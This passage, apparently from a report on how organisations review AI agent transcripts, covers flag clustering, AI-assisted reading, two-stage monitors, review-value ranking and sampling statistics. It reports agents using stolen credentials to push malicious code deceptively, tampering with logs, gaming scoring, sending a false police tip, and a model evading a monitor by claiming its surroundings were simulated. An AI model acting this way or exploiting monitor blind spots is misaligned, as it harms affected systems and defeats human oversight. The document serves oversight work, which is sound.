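Monitors often flag the same thing over and over. If a company's coding agents all use a tool that triggers a rule, the readers may get 300 flags that share one innocent explanation. *Clustering* sorts items into groups by similarity, so a person can read a few from each group and apply the verdict to the rest. If the 1,300 flags at the strict setting fell into 100 groups, reading three from each would take 50 hours instead of 217.

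Direct evidence on how well clustering works for agent transcripts is scarce. The Hugging Face investigation comes closest. Most of the 1.2 million "zz" entries were fragments of files that the agents had broken up to fit the board, and the investigators reassembled them into about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. This grouping was safe because the fragments belonged together. Sorting the messages by topic was harder, and the classifier was especially unreliable at separating attempts to trick the scoring system from attempts to tamper with logs, so METR combined the two categories. A programme that clusters its flags should also be willing to merge groups, at least where the difference wouldn't change what anyone does.

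Similar transcripts can also deserve different verdicts. In a group of 500 transcripts in which an agent fills in a web form, 499 might be harmless and one might be like the Philadelphia tip. A reader who picks three at random has a 0.6% chance of opening that one. Even if 10% of the group were problem items, three readings would miss all of them 73% of the time. Clustering is therefore much more useful for finding further problems near a known one than for clearing a group. Three harmless readings justify lowering the group's priority, but not assuming that the rest are harmless.

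### Handing the reading to AI agents

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, had six days at OpenAI's offices. They gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed trees of further agents, and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents looked for patterns and picked out a few passages for people to inspect.

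The first of three limits METR states on the results is that some errors may have gone undetected. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts, and the investigators took some time to notice such mistakes. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to review because it was difficult to follow and often failed to highlight what mattered most.

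The reading agents were also biased, often adopting the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under an innocent description, and the written account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Finally, the investigators could not rule out that the analysis agents were deceiving them, although they saw no instance of it. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

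The investigators thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been infeasible without AI in the time they had. Both judgements seem right. Together they suggest using AI agents to find things in transcripts, but being slower to trust them when they find nothing, because a person can check a passage that an agent picks out, while a report that a transcript is harmless gives them no specific passage to check.

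Anthropic has since documented the same tendency in a monitor. It tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run ends, on the incidents in which its models had attacked real systems. The monitors caught all but one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that no real harm was occurring. A different set of monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably.

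Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests a partial remedy. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results without the rest of the transcript, the copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system. A programme could therefore have one judge read only the actions and their results, and another read the whole transcript, since the written reasoning is too useful for detecting sandbagging to drop altogether. Disagreement between the two judges would be a good reason to send the transcript to a person.

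Human review can also help after automated scoring. In one test, Anthropic's automated auditor, working alone, identified only one of three models built to commit sabotage. A person who read some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour found the evidence needed to catch the other two. Useful transcripts were already near the top of the ranking, but the right conclusion was missing from the automated report.

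### When a second automated stage helps

A programme can also put a slower, more careful monitor behind a quick one. In the running example, suppose that the second monitor reads the 50,400 or so flags from the broad setting and keeps 75% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones. It passes on 300 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, the same as the strict setting. The organisation runs the more expensive monitor on only 5% of its transcripts.

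That 2% is harder to achieve than it looks because it has to hold among harmless items that have already triggered one monitor, which are the ones that most resemble problems. If both stages make the same mistakes, the second removes very little. The second stage also can't recover the 100 problem items that the first stage missed, because it receives only flagged items.

The second stage may also repeat the first stage's judgment. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain of six AI agents, each of which completed a step and filed a report. An AI auditor read the reports and named the step, if any, where a fault had entered. When there was no fault but an agent raised an alarm anyway, the auditor wrongly blamed a step in 34.4% of episodes with one model running the agents and in 62.6% with another. It blamed no step in 7,996 fault-free episodes where no agent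 raised an alarm, so its false accusations followed from the alarms it had read.

The same dependence appeared with real faults. When one of the models ran the agents, no agent named the true source of the fault in 59.5% of episodes. In those episodes, the auditor found the source 4.1% of the time from the reports and 60.3% of the time from the original documents. Arslan then deleted the clause in which each agent stated where it thought the fault had begun, but kept the agent's observations. Accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2%. In episodes where an agent had named the right step, however, the deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%.

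On those figures, hiding the earlier conclusion helps whenever that conclusion is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. More than 99% of the flags at the broad setting are wrong, so a second stage there should probably receive the transcript without the first monitor's verdict. The experiment concerned faults in simulated shipments, and the exact error rate above which hiding helps will differ for agent logs. In a second simulation, of software delivery, Arslan found no clear disadvantage to hiding the conclusion.

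Whether a second stage saves work overall depends on what happens to the items it rejects. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, analyse a workflow in which AI systems produce outputs, an automated judge screens some of them, and people must approve each output before release. The AI redoes anything the judge rejects. In their numerical example, 30% of outputs are wrong, and the judge rejects 10% of the correct outputs and accepts 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 outputs, it therefore passes 63 correct and 6 wrong ones.

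The judge helps if reviewers are the bottleneck, because they read 69 outputs instead of 100, and 91% of those are fit for approval instead of 70%. If the AI systems are the bottleneck, using the judge is a loss, because 100 attempts now yield 63 approved outputs instead of 70. The judge has sent seven good outputs back for unnecessary rework, which takes the place of new tasks.

The best policy therefore changes with the number of reviewers. The example has enough capacity for five AI workers and three judges. With up to about six reviewers, everything should go through the judge. With slightly more, the judge is at capacity and the surplus should go straight to people. From a little over seven reviewers, the organisation should use the judge less, even though the judge has spare capacity, and with ten or more it should not use the judge at all.

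Most programmes that read agent logs are very short of reviewers, which favours a second stage. But Lin and Zhang model the approval of outputs, where people read everything that the judge accepts and can catch its mistakes. In a queue of flags, people read only what the second stage keeps. If it drops a true flag, nobody reviews the problem item, which is archived as having been through two automated checks. Programmes should therefore keep dropped flags in a separate pool that readers can sample later.

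The rework problem returns when a monitor can block an agent or withdraw a training environment, because somebody has to repeat or repair what it stopped. In the running example, a blocking monitor would halt about 1,000 harmless runs a month at the strict setting and about 50,000 at the broad setting. Lin and Zhang assume that each new attempt at a task has the same chance of success, whatever happened to the earlier ones. That is optimistic for agents, because if a harmless feature of the task triggered the monitor, it will probably do so again on the next attempt, and a person will have to release the run.

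## Ranking flagged items for human reading

At the broad setting, the monitor in the running example raises about 50,400 flags a month, and the readers can read 2,000. The obvious order is by the monitor's score. The readers would then start with the roughly 1,300 flags that the strict setting also raises, and spend their other 700 readings on the remaining 49,100, of which 100 are correct. If the scores within that group don't help separate correct flags from false ones, the readers would find one or two problem items in those 700 readings.

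Ranking flagged items by score puts the most likely problems first, but it doesn't account for how bad each problem would be, whether reading the item would help, or how long reading it would take.

### The formula

Review value, the expected harm prevented per minute of reading, is

v = p × h × c / t,

where p is the probability that the item is a problem item, h is the harm it would do if nobody read it, c is the chance that review changes the outcome, and t is the reading time. The chance c depends on whether the reader recognises the problem and on whether anybody can still do something about it.

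| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a problem | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Harm | 1 | 20 |
| Chance that review changes the outcome | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Reading time | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Harm prevented per reading | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Review value per minute | 0.012 | 0.060 |

Item A might be a summary with a doubtful figure that has already gone out, and item B a change to payment software that goes live tomorrow. B ranks first, although it is only a sixth as likely to be a problem and takes three times as long to read. An hour spent reading items like B prevents 3.6 units of harm, compared with 0.72 for items like A. The units are arbitrary because only the ratios affect the order. The estimates can be fairly rough, since A would overtake B only if B's harm were below 4 instead of 20.

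Readers should sort the flagged items by v, the value per minute of reading, and work down from the highest until the time budget runs out. If a reader spends a minute on an item worth 0.012 a minute while one worth 0.060 a minute stays unread, moving that minute to the second item gains 0.048. The best plan leaves no such gain available, so every item read is worth at least as much per minute as any item left unread.

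In the running example, suppose 500 of the lower-scoring flags concern agents that changed something on an outside system. Ten of these are problem items with a harm of 20, and every other problem item has a harm of 1. Each reading takes ten minutes. Readers recognise 80% of problem items and prevent the harm from each one they recognise. Reading one flag from this group therefore prevents 0.02 × 20 × 0.8 = 0.32 units of harm on average, compared with about 0.18 for a flag from the strict setting. If the readers read both groups, they recognise 248 problem items, prevent 400 units of harm and have 200 readings left. In score order, they would recognise 241 and prevent about 243 units. A manager who counted only the problems caught would see almost no difference between the two approaches.

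### When descending order fails

The swap argument depends on reading time being divisible, but a half-read transcript may be worth nothing. Park and colleagues point out that choosing whole items of different lengths is a *knapsack problem*, and taking items in descending order only approximates the best choice. With 15 minutes left, a reader following the rule would take a five-minute item worth 0.5 in total, then have too little time for item B, which is worth 0.9. The loss is never more than the value of the first item that doesn't fit. That is trivial over 333 hours but can matter in a short shift.

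Deadlines cause bigger losses. Suppose two items each take ten minutes to read. The first is worth 1.0 if someone reads it at any time today. The second is worth 0.5, but only if someone reads it in the next ten minutes, because the agent is about to send an email. A reviewer who starts with the highest-value item will miss the deadline on the second, but one who reads the second item first can get the full value of both.

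Some items make sense only when read together. Two agents that pass messages to each other, as OpenAI's did before the break-in at Hugging Face, may each leave a transcript that looks harmless alone. If two ten-minute transcripts are worth 0.1 each on their own but 3 as a pair, the queue should list the pair as one 20-minute item worth 0.15 a minute. It is hard to know which items belong together, but shared accounts, files or web addresses are the usual clues.

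The rule also fails when items are correlated, because each verdict changes the value of reading the items still waiting. If 300 flags probably have the same cause, the first reading is worth far more than its own v, since it may lead to a repair that deals with all of them. After that repair, reading the other 299 may be worth very little. A programme should therefore recalculate the order after each batch of verdicts instead of setting it once a month.

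### Two tests with fixed budgets

Park and colleagues compared ranking by review value with ranking by risk alone. They used 720 answers, half of them wrong, built from public collections of questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Each queue had room for 144 answers. Ranking by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unread. Ranking by review value left 60.0%, the lowest possible figure, since at most 144 of the 360 wrong answers could be read.

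The two rankings differed on a second measure, the share of wrong answers still uncorrected after review, which was 88.1% for the risk ranking and 71.6% for the review-value ranking. The risk ranking's queue held about 43 wrong answers that counted as correctable in the benchmark, and the review-value ranking's queue held about 102.

That gap depends heavily on how the researchers built the benchmark. They set the correctability of each type of error by hand, from 1.00 for a changed number down to 0.09 for a claim stretched beyond its evidence. They also decided by type which errors counted as corrected, so a changed number always counted and a stretched claim never did. The ranking and the measure therefore favoured the same errors. When the researchers raised the settings behind the correctability scores by 0.2, the gap disappeared (88.8% against 88.1%), although it remained after 84% of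 random changes of up to 0.3. No person corrected anything, and the test treated every answer as taking the same effort to read, so it provides no evidence about reading time.

Ranking by review value also left 66.8% of errors unread when weighted by their assumed harm, compared with 54.9% for ranking by risk, because the benchmark treated most of the more harmful errors as hard to correct. The result is best read as showing that c can change a queue a great deal. A programme that uses c should estimate it from its own records of what happened after each reading.

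*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful comparison for judging how sophisticated the ranking needs to be. The study used 26,710 cases in which a person had rated two AI answers against each other on four criteria, then chosen an overall winner or called a tie. A simple formula averaged the four ratings to pick a winner. In 487 cases, under 2%, it picked the answer the person had rejected. The researchers then measured how many of these errors would appear in review queues of different sizes.

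One queue used a simple rule that prioritised cases where two criteria favoured one answer, one favoured the other and the fourth was tied. Another used a statistical model trained on 18,674 earlier cases.

| Share of cases in the queue | Errors queued by the plain rule | Errors queued by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5% | 13.1% |
| 5% | 32.5% | 42.9% |
| 8.3% | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| 20% | 59.9% | 76.3% |

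The rule picks out 2,222 cases (8.3% of the total), and when the review budget is exactly that size, it does as well as the model. With a smaller budget it does worse, because it doesn't rank the cases it picks. With a larger budget, it has to fill the remaining places at random. When the researchers also counted cases where the person had called a tie, the trained model did better at every size. These figures count the errors that reach the queue, but don't measure whether a reader would correct them or how long that would take.

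A new programme with few past verdicts can reasonably start with a rule that flags about as many items as its readers can manage. Once the rule flags more than they can read, the programme needs to rank the flagged items.

### Queues in content moderation

Social media companies have run queues like this for years, on a far larger scale than any published AI review programme. Meta considers how severe the potential harm is, how quickly people are sharing the content, and how likely it is to break the rules (*How Meta prioritizes content for review*, 2024). Severity and spread together make up h, and likelihood is p. Meta's reviewers used to spend most of their time on content that users had reported, much of which was harmless or minor.

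Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, describe the system behind Meta's queue at that time. About 15,000 reviewers were reading more than two million pieces of content a day. The system valued each piece at

(predicted future views + constant) × severity.

The constant keeps severe content with few viewers from ranking at the bottom. An agent log has no viewers, but the ranking could instead use the number of people, accounts or systems that an action affects.

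Meta used many models to score content for different kinds of violation, and their scores were not directly comparable. The system used reviewers' verdicts to estimate how severe the content at each score had been, and rescaled each model's scores to match. It updated these corrections every five minutes and gave less weight to older verdicts, since people who post forbidden material change their methods. It also raised scores where it had few verdicts to go on, so that a new model's flags would reach reviewers, whose verdicts would show how well the model worked.

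The system also accounted for deadlines by giving priority to the content whose value was changing fastest, rather than the content with the highest value. This followed the *cµ rule* from queueing theory, which in its simplest form is to take the job for which delay does the most harm per minute of work. A post that a million people have already seen can wait longer than one that is about to spread. By the same reasoning, a transcript from an agent that is still running should usually come before one from an agent that stopped last week.

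Meta tested the system for 12 days in August 2021 on about 2.1 million reviews, split between the new ranking and its predecessor. With the same reviewer capacity, the new ranking raised the total value of the reviewed content by 13%. The 95% interval runs from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true gain could be close to zero or nearly double the estimate. Meta estimated that the old ranking would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to match the new one. Meta calculated value with its own formula, which includes predicted views and doesn't directly measure the harm people would have suffered.

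LinkedIn's system decides about 10% of queued content by itself, according to Social Media Today. Where a machine has already acted, human review also serves to undo its mistakes. *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice*, from the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, covers software that compares images with known files to detect intimate images shared without consent. Under the draft, the share of matches that people check should depend on how reliable the detection is, how severe the harm could be and what a wrong decision would do.

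The same applies to a monitor that blocks agents. If k is the loss from leaving a harmless run blocked, reading a blocked item is worth roughly (1 − p) × k / t, provided the reader would release it. Readers should therefore reverse the usual order and start with the blocked runs that look least suspicious, because those are the most likely to be mistakes.

### Matching items to readers

In practice, c depends on who reads the item, though we have so far treated readers as interchangeable. One person may be good at spotting tampered code and another at checking claims against a source. *Learning to defer* methods predict, for each case, whether a model or a particular person is more likely to decide correctly, and send the case to that model or person. Without a limit on workload, they may send everything to the best reader.

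*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds a limit on how many cases each expert can review. One model classifies the cases, and a second predicts how likely each expert is to be right on a given case. A solver then assigns a whole batch at once to maximise the expected number of correct decisions within those limits. The method can also weight some mistakes more heavily than others. The second model needs only one expert's verdict per past case, which is all that most organisations have.

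The researchers tested this on applications to open bank accounts, about 1% of which were fraudulent. An alert model flagged some applications, and the method divided the alerts among nine simulated analysts and a classifier. They report that the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. In five of six scenarios, the cost was 9% to 19% lower than with random assignment. In the sixth, the method did no better than random assignment, and its predictions of which analysts would be right were useless. The simulated analysts' mistakes followed a formula based on each application's features, which makes them easier to learn than real people's mistakes.

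Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, show that the best assignment has a simple form. Each reader a has a "shadow price" λ, which rises with the demand for that reader's time, and each case x goes to whoever has the highest value of

(chance that reader a is right on x) − λ for reader a.

Suppose Ana is right on 90% of code transcripts and 85% of customer-service transcripts, while Ben is right on 60% and 80%. The two kinds are equally common, and each reader can take half the work. Ana is better at both, so her time is in more demand. Subtracting 10 percentage points from her figures to account for this leaves 80% and 75%. Each kind then goes to the reader with the higher figure, so Ana reads the code and Ben reads the customer-service transcripts. Together they are right 85% of the time, compared with about 79% under random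 assignment.

The method learns the readers' abilities as the work proceeds, along with a penalty for assigning cases to each reader. The penalty rises after each assignment above that reader's share. In tests with classifiers, language models and human labels of noisy images, the method made fewer errors than random assignment for every division of the work tested. Assigning cases in medium-sized batches worked better than assigning them one at a time, but caused some delay. Very large batches did worse because the method had fewer chances to learn.

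The tests, though, supplied the right answer immediately after every decision, which a review programme can rarely do. Its staff usually learn that a reader was wrong only when a second person reads the same transcript or the harm comes to light. A team of fifty would gain more from software that divides the work than the two reviewers in the running example, who can probably divide it sensibly themselves.

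Alves and colleagues also warn that giving the best analyst the hardest cases will raise that analyst's error rate, which may then look worse than a colleague's. They suggest occasionally giving everyone some random cases, both to compare people fairly and to retrain the system as people change.

### Asking about part of an item

A reader doesn't always need to judge the whole item. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which an AI scores several aspects of a long document and a person gives an opinion on only a few of them. In the simplest version of the method, the value of asking about one aspect is how much the human opinion varies in ways the AI's scores don't predict, multiplied by how much that variation affects the final decision. Human opinions are therefore much more useful when the AI gives nearly every document the same score than when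 it always scores two points too high, because a formula can subtract the two points.

They applied this to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with ten aspects for each paper, to predict the average score that reviewers gave. Combining one AI model's scores with human opinions on three aspects gave an average error of 0.475 points, slightly lower than the 0.481 from human opinions on all ten. The AI's scores alone gave an error of about 0.70. Asking people about the aspects where the AI seemed most likely to disagree with them worked considerably worse.

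The method chose originality, significance and whether the evidence supports the claims as the three aspects for every paper, so a fixed list would have worked just as well here. A language model extracted the human opinions from existing reviews, so nobody answered a shorter set of questions. The researchers make no claim about hours saved, because somebody still has to read the paper.

Reading time is likely to limit the benefit for transcripts as well. The benefit is greatest when a question comes with a short passage. In the Philadelphia case, a reader would have needed a few minutes to answer "Does anything on this page support the tip?" but could have taken much longer to answer "Is this transcript acceptable?" and given a worse answer.

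### Scores and harm estimates that mislead

The formula requires a probability, but most monitors produce scores that only look like probabilities. A monitor is *calibrated* if about 30% of the items it scores at 0.30 are problem items, and similarly for other scores. Poor calibration doesn't affect a ranking based on one monitor's score alone, as long as higher scores still mean higher risk, but it can badly distort a ranking that multiplies the score by harm or merges two monitors' lists. If item B's true probability is 0.005 rather than 0.05, its review value drops to 0.006 a minute, half of item A's.

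The fix is to group past flags by monitor and score, then replace each score with the share of its group that readers confirmed. If they read 200 flags in a group and confirmed four, p is about 0.02. These shares include the readers' mistakes, and they are biased because they come only from flags that somebody chose to read. Shares from small groups are also uncertain. If readers find no problems in 20 flags, the true share could still be as high as 14%, which at a harm of 20 would put the group near the top of the queue.

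Errors in harm estimates are harder to notice. People usually base these estimates on past incidents, so a kind of harm that nobody has seen gets a low number or none. Before July 2026, for example, few people would have assigned much harm to an agent filling in a web form. Because the formula multiplies its factors, a zero in any of them puts an item at the bottom of the ranking, however high the others are. Tan and colleagues had a similar problem when their method never chose the ethics aspect, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it and there was almost no variation to learn from. They recommend that the organisation decide in advance which subjects a person must always judge, and found that including ethics added one question per paper and hardly affected accuracy.

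A review programme can do the same with a short list of actions that a person always reviews, such as an AI contacting the police or changing its own logs. It can also assign a minimum harm value to every unfamiliar type of flag, much as Meta's constant does for content with few views. c should include the chance of preventing a repetition. Someone who read the transcript that day could not have unsent the false tip, but could have stopped the assignment that produced it.

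### Flags that never reach the front

In the running example, the readers leave about 48,400 of the broad setting's flags unread each month. If new flags keep arriving in the same mix, a flag that misses the cut-off this month will miss it again next month, and about 580,000 unread flags would build up in a year. Readers may never see certain kinds of problem. In Park and colleagues' main test, the review-value ranking placed all 60 stretched claims below the cut-off.

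Meta has handled its backlog by closing reports. CYRILLA, an online collection of digital-rights cases, describes a post with about 20,000 views that a user reported three times in February 2023. Meta closed the reports without human review. It told its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions, that a report closes automatically if nobody reviews it within 48 hours. Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech* covers a post that users reported six times after it appeared in September 2020. Automated systems decided or closed four of the reports. Human reviewers read the other two and also left the post up, so ranking the reports higher would not have been enough to get it removed.

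A common remedy is to raise an item's priority as it waits, for example by ranking on v + g × (days waited). If g is 0.004, item A rises from 0.012 to item B's starting value of 0.060 after 12 days, and from then on it outranks any new item that starts at that value. This suits a queue that overflows in some months and empties in others, because every item is read by the time the queue empties.

Raising a flag's priority as it waits works badly when flags always arrive faster than people can read them. Every old flag eventually outranks every new one, so the readers work roughly in order of arrival and the delay keeps growing. With 50,400 flags arriving and 2,000 being read each month, they could finish the year still reading flags from the first month or so. An urgent flag like item B would have only a 12-day head start over a trivial one.

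A programme that always has more flags than it can read does better to choose most of its readings by review value and reserve a fixed number, say 100 of the 2,000, for flags picked at random from those below the cut-off. It can then close the remaining flags after a set period, provided that it records them as "closed unread" and keeps the transcripts available.

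## Sampling the items that nothing flagged

At the strict setting, the monitor in the running example leaves about 998,700 transcripts unflagged, and 200 of them are problem items. Reviewers who open only flagged transcripts can't tell whether the monitor misses 200 a month or 20,000, and they never see the kinds of problems that nobody thought to make it detect.

After reading the flagged transcripts, the readers can read 700 more that month. Suppose they use all 700 readings on random transcripts from the unflagged pool, although other work will compete for that time. Those transcripts will contain 700 × 200 / 998,700 = 0.14 problem items on average, of which the readers will recognise 0.11. They will find nothing in about 89% of months, so this reading mainly helps set an upper limit on how common problems could be in the unflagged pool.

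### The rule of three

Suppose that a share b of the pool are problem items, and that a reader draws n items at random and recognises every problem among them. The chance that one reading turns up nothing is 1 − b, so the chance that all n turn up nothing is (1 − b)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of b at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − b) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When b is small, ln(1 − b) is close to −b, so

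b ≈ 3 / n.

This is the *rule of three*. The 3 becomes 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. If the true rate were above 3 / n, a clean sample would be unlikely, but the true rate may be far below that limit.

Drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical studies, warns that finding no events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and advises asking how thorough the methods of detection were. In the running example that question has a numerical answer, because the readers recognise 80% of the problem items they read. Each reading then reveals a problem with probability 0.8b instead of b, and the limit becomes

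b ≈ 3 / (0.8 × n).

With 700 clean readings, the upper limit on the problem rate is 3 / (0.8 × 700), or 0.54%. At that rate, a pool of 998,700 transcripts could contain up to about 5,350 problem items, though it actually contains 200. To show that the rate is below 0.02%, the readers would need 3 / (0.8 × 0.0002) = 18,750 clean readings. That would take 3,125 hours, or about 27 months of their spare readings.

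Even 18,750 readings would probably not be enough, because they support the claim only if the readers recognise no problem items. If the true rate were 0.01%, half the rate the organisation wants to rule out, the chance of their recognising none would be only 22%. If they recognised one, the 3 in the formula would become 4.74, and they would need about 29,600 readings to support the same claim.

| Problem items recognised in 700 readings | Upper limit on the rate | Most problem items in the pool |
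|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54% | about 5,350 |
| 1 | 0.85% | about 8,450 |
| 2 | 1.13% | about 11,200 |

The same 700 readings are much better at revealing a large failure. Suppose an update stops the monitor from reading one product's transcripts properly, and problem items now make up 1% of the unflagged pool. The readers would recognise between five and six of them in an average month, and the chance of recognising none in a given month would be less than 1 in 250. An organisation that has never sampled its unflagged pool can't rule out a failure of that size.

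Combining months lowers the limit. A year of clean samples, or 8,400 readings, would bring it down to 0.045%, which is about 450 problem items a month. The organisation has about a one in four chance of getting a full year of clean samples. It also has to assume that the rate stayed the same all year, which is hard to defend if it changed its model or its monitor during that time.

### What the limit leaves out

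The limit applies to the pool as a whole and is little help in judging any one part of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug-safety staff can apply the rule to subgroups, such as patients of one sex or age. In the running example, test runs make up 9% of the transcripts, so about 63 of the 700 transcripts read would be test runs. If all 63 are clean, the limit for test runs is about 6%, which again comes to roughly 5,350 problem items. So even with a clean sample, all 5,350 could be in the test runs, where the riskiest work may be.

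The 80% figure is also an average. Perhaps the readers recognise nearly all tampered code but hardly ever notice an invented fact, because they don't open the source. A clean sample would then give almost no evidence of how common invented facts are, however many transcripts they read. If the true average were 50%, the limit after 700 readings would rise from 5,350 problem items to about 8,560.

Random sampling is especially poor at finding problems that show only when someone reads two transcripts together. A random sample of 700 has about a one in two million chance of including both transcripts in a given pair. Drawing accounts or projects at random and reading everything in each would keep related transcripts together. But it would produce far fewer independent draws for the same hours of reading, so the simple rule of three would no longer apply.

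### Discovery sampling in financial audits

Auditors of company accounts use the same arithmetic in *discovery sampling*, a method for errors that should hardly ever occur, such as forged approvals. The auditor first chooses a critical rate, an error rate that would be unacceptable to miss, and then works out how many records to check to have, say, a 95% chance of seeing at least one error if the true rate is that high. For a critical rate of 1%, the auditor needs to check 299 records. If none contains an error, the test has passed. If the auditor finds even one, they stop the test, investigate how the error happened, and usually check many more records.

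An AI review programme could follow the same order and choose the critical rate before anyone starts reading. This prevents a manager from deciding afterwards that 700 clean readings were reassuring. If reviewers recognise 80% of the problems they read, 700 readings are enough to test for a critical rate of about 0.54%. If that rate is too high for the harm in question, the organisation knows before it starts that it needs a larger sample.

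Deciding in advance what to do after a single find is just as useful, because one find gives a poor estimate of the total number of problem items. The readers in the running example will recognise a problem item in the unflagged pool about once every nine months. In that month the natural estimate of the total is 998,700 × 1 / (0.8 × 700), or about 1,780 problem items, nearly nine times the true total of 200. In the other months the estimate is zero. The estimates average out to the true total over many years, but no single month's estimate is close to it. The transcript is more useful than the estimate, because the team can read others from the same account or task, work out why the monitor missed it, and run a corrected monitor over the whole pool.

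The comparison with accounting has a limit. An auditor can usually tell whether an invoice has a valid approval by checking another document. Judging whether an agent exceeded its instructions may take much longer, so the 0.8 in the formula has no close equivalent in a simple test of approvals.

### Stratified sampling

Unlike a simple random sample, *stratified sampling* uses what the organisation already knows about the pool. It divides the pool into groups, called strata, and draws items at random from each. The organisation can then guarantee that a small but worrying source, such as test runs, gets enough readings to support its own limit. If group h has N_h items and a share p_h of those read are problem items, the estimated total number of problem items in the pool is the sum of N_h × p_h over all the groups.

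The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out in 1934 how to divide a sample among groups so that the estimated total is as precise as possible. Under *Neyman allocation*, the number of readings from each group is proportional to

N_h × √(p_h × (1 − p_h)).

The square root measures how much the items in the group differ. If some groups take longer to read, the organisation also divides by the square root of the reading time.

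In the running example, the monitor's broad setting can supply the groups. It flags 49,100 of the transcripts that the strict setting does not flag, including half of the 200 missed problem items.

| | Flagged only at the broad setting | Flagged at neither setting |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 49,100 | 949,600 |
| Problem items | 100 | 100 |
| Base rate | 0.20% | 0.011% |
| Readings in proportion to size | 34 | 666 |
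| Readings under Neyman allocation | 130 | 570 |

Problem items are 19 times as common in the first group, yet it gets less than a fifth of the readings. The second group is so large that a small error in its estimated rate has a big effect on the estimated total. Using all 700 readings on the first group would catch more problems, but the team would learn nothing about the other 949,600 transcripts.

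Neyman allocation takes a few minutes of arithmetic and makes 700 readings as informative as about 980 from a simple random sample. The sample is still too small to give a useful estimate. Even if the readers recognised every problem item, the standard error of the estimated total would be about 450, more than twice the total.

The rule also requires the rates that the organisation is trying to learn, so in practice it starts from guesses or an earlier sample. A group with no known problems has an estimated rate of zero, and the formula gives it no readings, so every group needs a fixed minimum.

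### Sampling by risk and correcting for it

*Risk-based sampling* gives each item its own probability of selection, with higher probabilities for items that look riskier. Unlike reading the top of a ranked list, it gives every item some chance of selection, and the organisation knows what that chance is.

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 transcripts. A risk score marks 100 of them as risky, and 20 of those are problem transcripts. The other 900 also contain 20. Readers review half of the risky transcripts and a tenth of the rest, 140 in all. In a typical draw, they find 10 problem transcripts among the risky ones and 2 among the rest. The raw rate is 12 / 140, or 8.6%, more than double the true rate of 4%, because risky transcripts are overrepresented in the sample.

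The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the standard correction in 1952. Each problem item in the sample counts as 1 divided by its inclusion probability:

10 / 0.5 + 2 / 0.1 = 20 + 20 = 40.

Forty problem items in 1,000 transcripts is 4%, which is the correct rate. The correction works because an item with probability π of being sampled counts as 1 / π when it is sampled, so its average contribution is exactly 1. This holds however bad the risk score is, as long as every item has some chance of being sampled and the organisation recorded the probabilities when it drew the sample.

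*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes a way to draw such a sample in one pass through the records. The program gives each item a weight w and a random number u between 0 and 1, calculates u^(1/w), and keeps the items with the largest results. An item with a high weight usually gets a high result, but any item can get one.

Social media companies have the most experience with this kind of measurement. Facebook (2019) said it estimated how often people saw forbidden content by labelling a sample of what they had seen. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing site, does this daily with a risk-based sample. Each item's weight is its views multiplied by a risk score, plus a small constant that keeps low-scoring content in the draw.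 New content without a score gets a typical one, so it isn't left out. A language model labels the sample, and people check some of its labels.

In three policy areas, sampling with the risk score found 6 to 11.4 times as much violating content as sampling by views alone, with the same number of labels. Pinterest does not disclose the actual rates, so Dobi and colleagues measured the effect on precision in a simulation. In a sample of 10,000, using the risk score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. When they made the score much less accurate, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the interval grew by 63%. An organisation with a mediocre monitor can therefore still use its scores to choose which items to sample, but the estimate will be less precise.

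### When an inclusion probability is too small

Pushing the draw too far towards risky items can make the estimate from a single sample badly wrong. Suppose that one of the 40 problem items in the small example looks so harmless that its inclusion probability is 0.001. In 999 samples out of 1,000 it doesn't appear, and the estimate averages 39. In the remaining sample it counts as 1,000, so the estimate jumps to about 1,039, which is more than the number of transcripts. The average over all samples is still 40, but an organisation that draws only one sample doesn't benefit from that averaging. An item with an inclusion probability of 0.1 would add at most 10 to the estimate.

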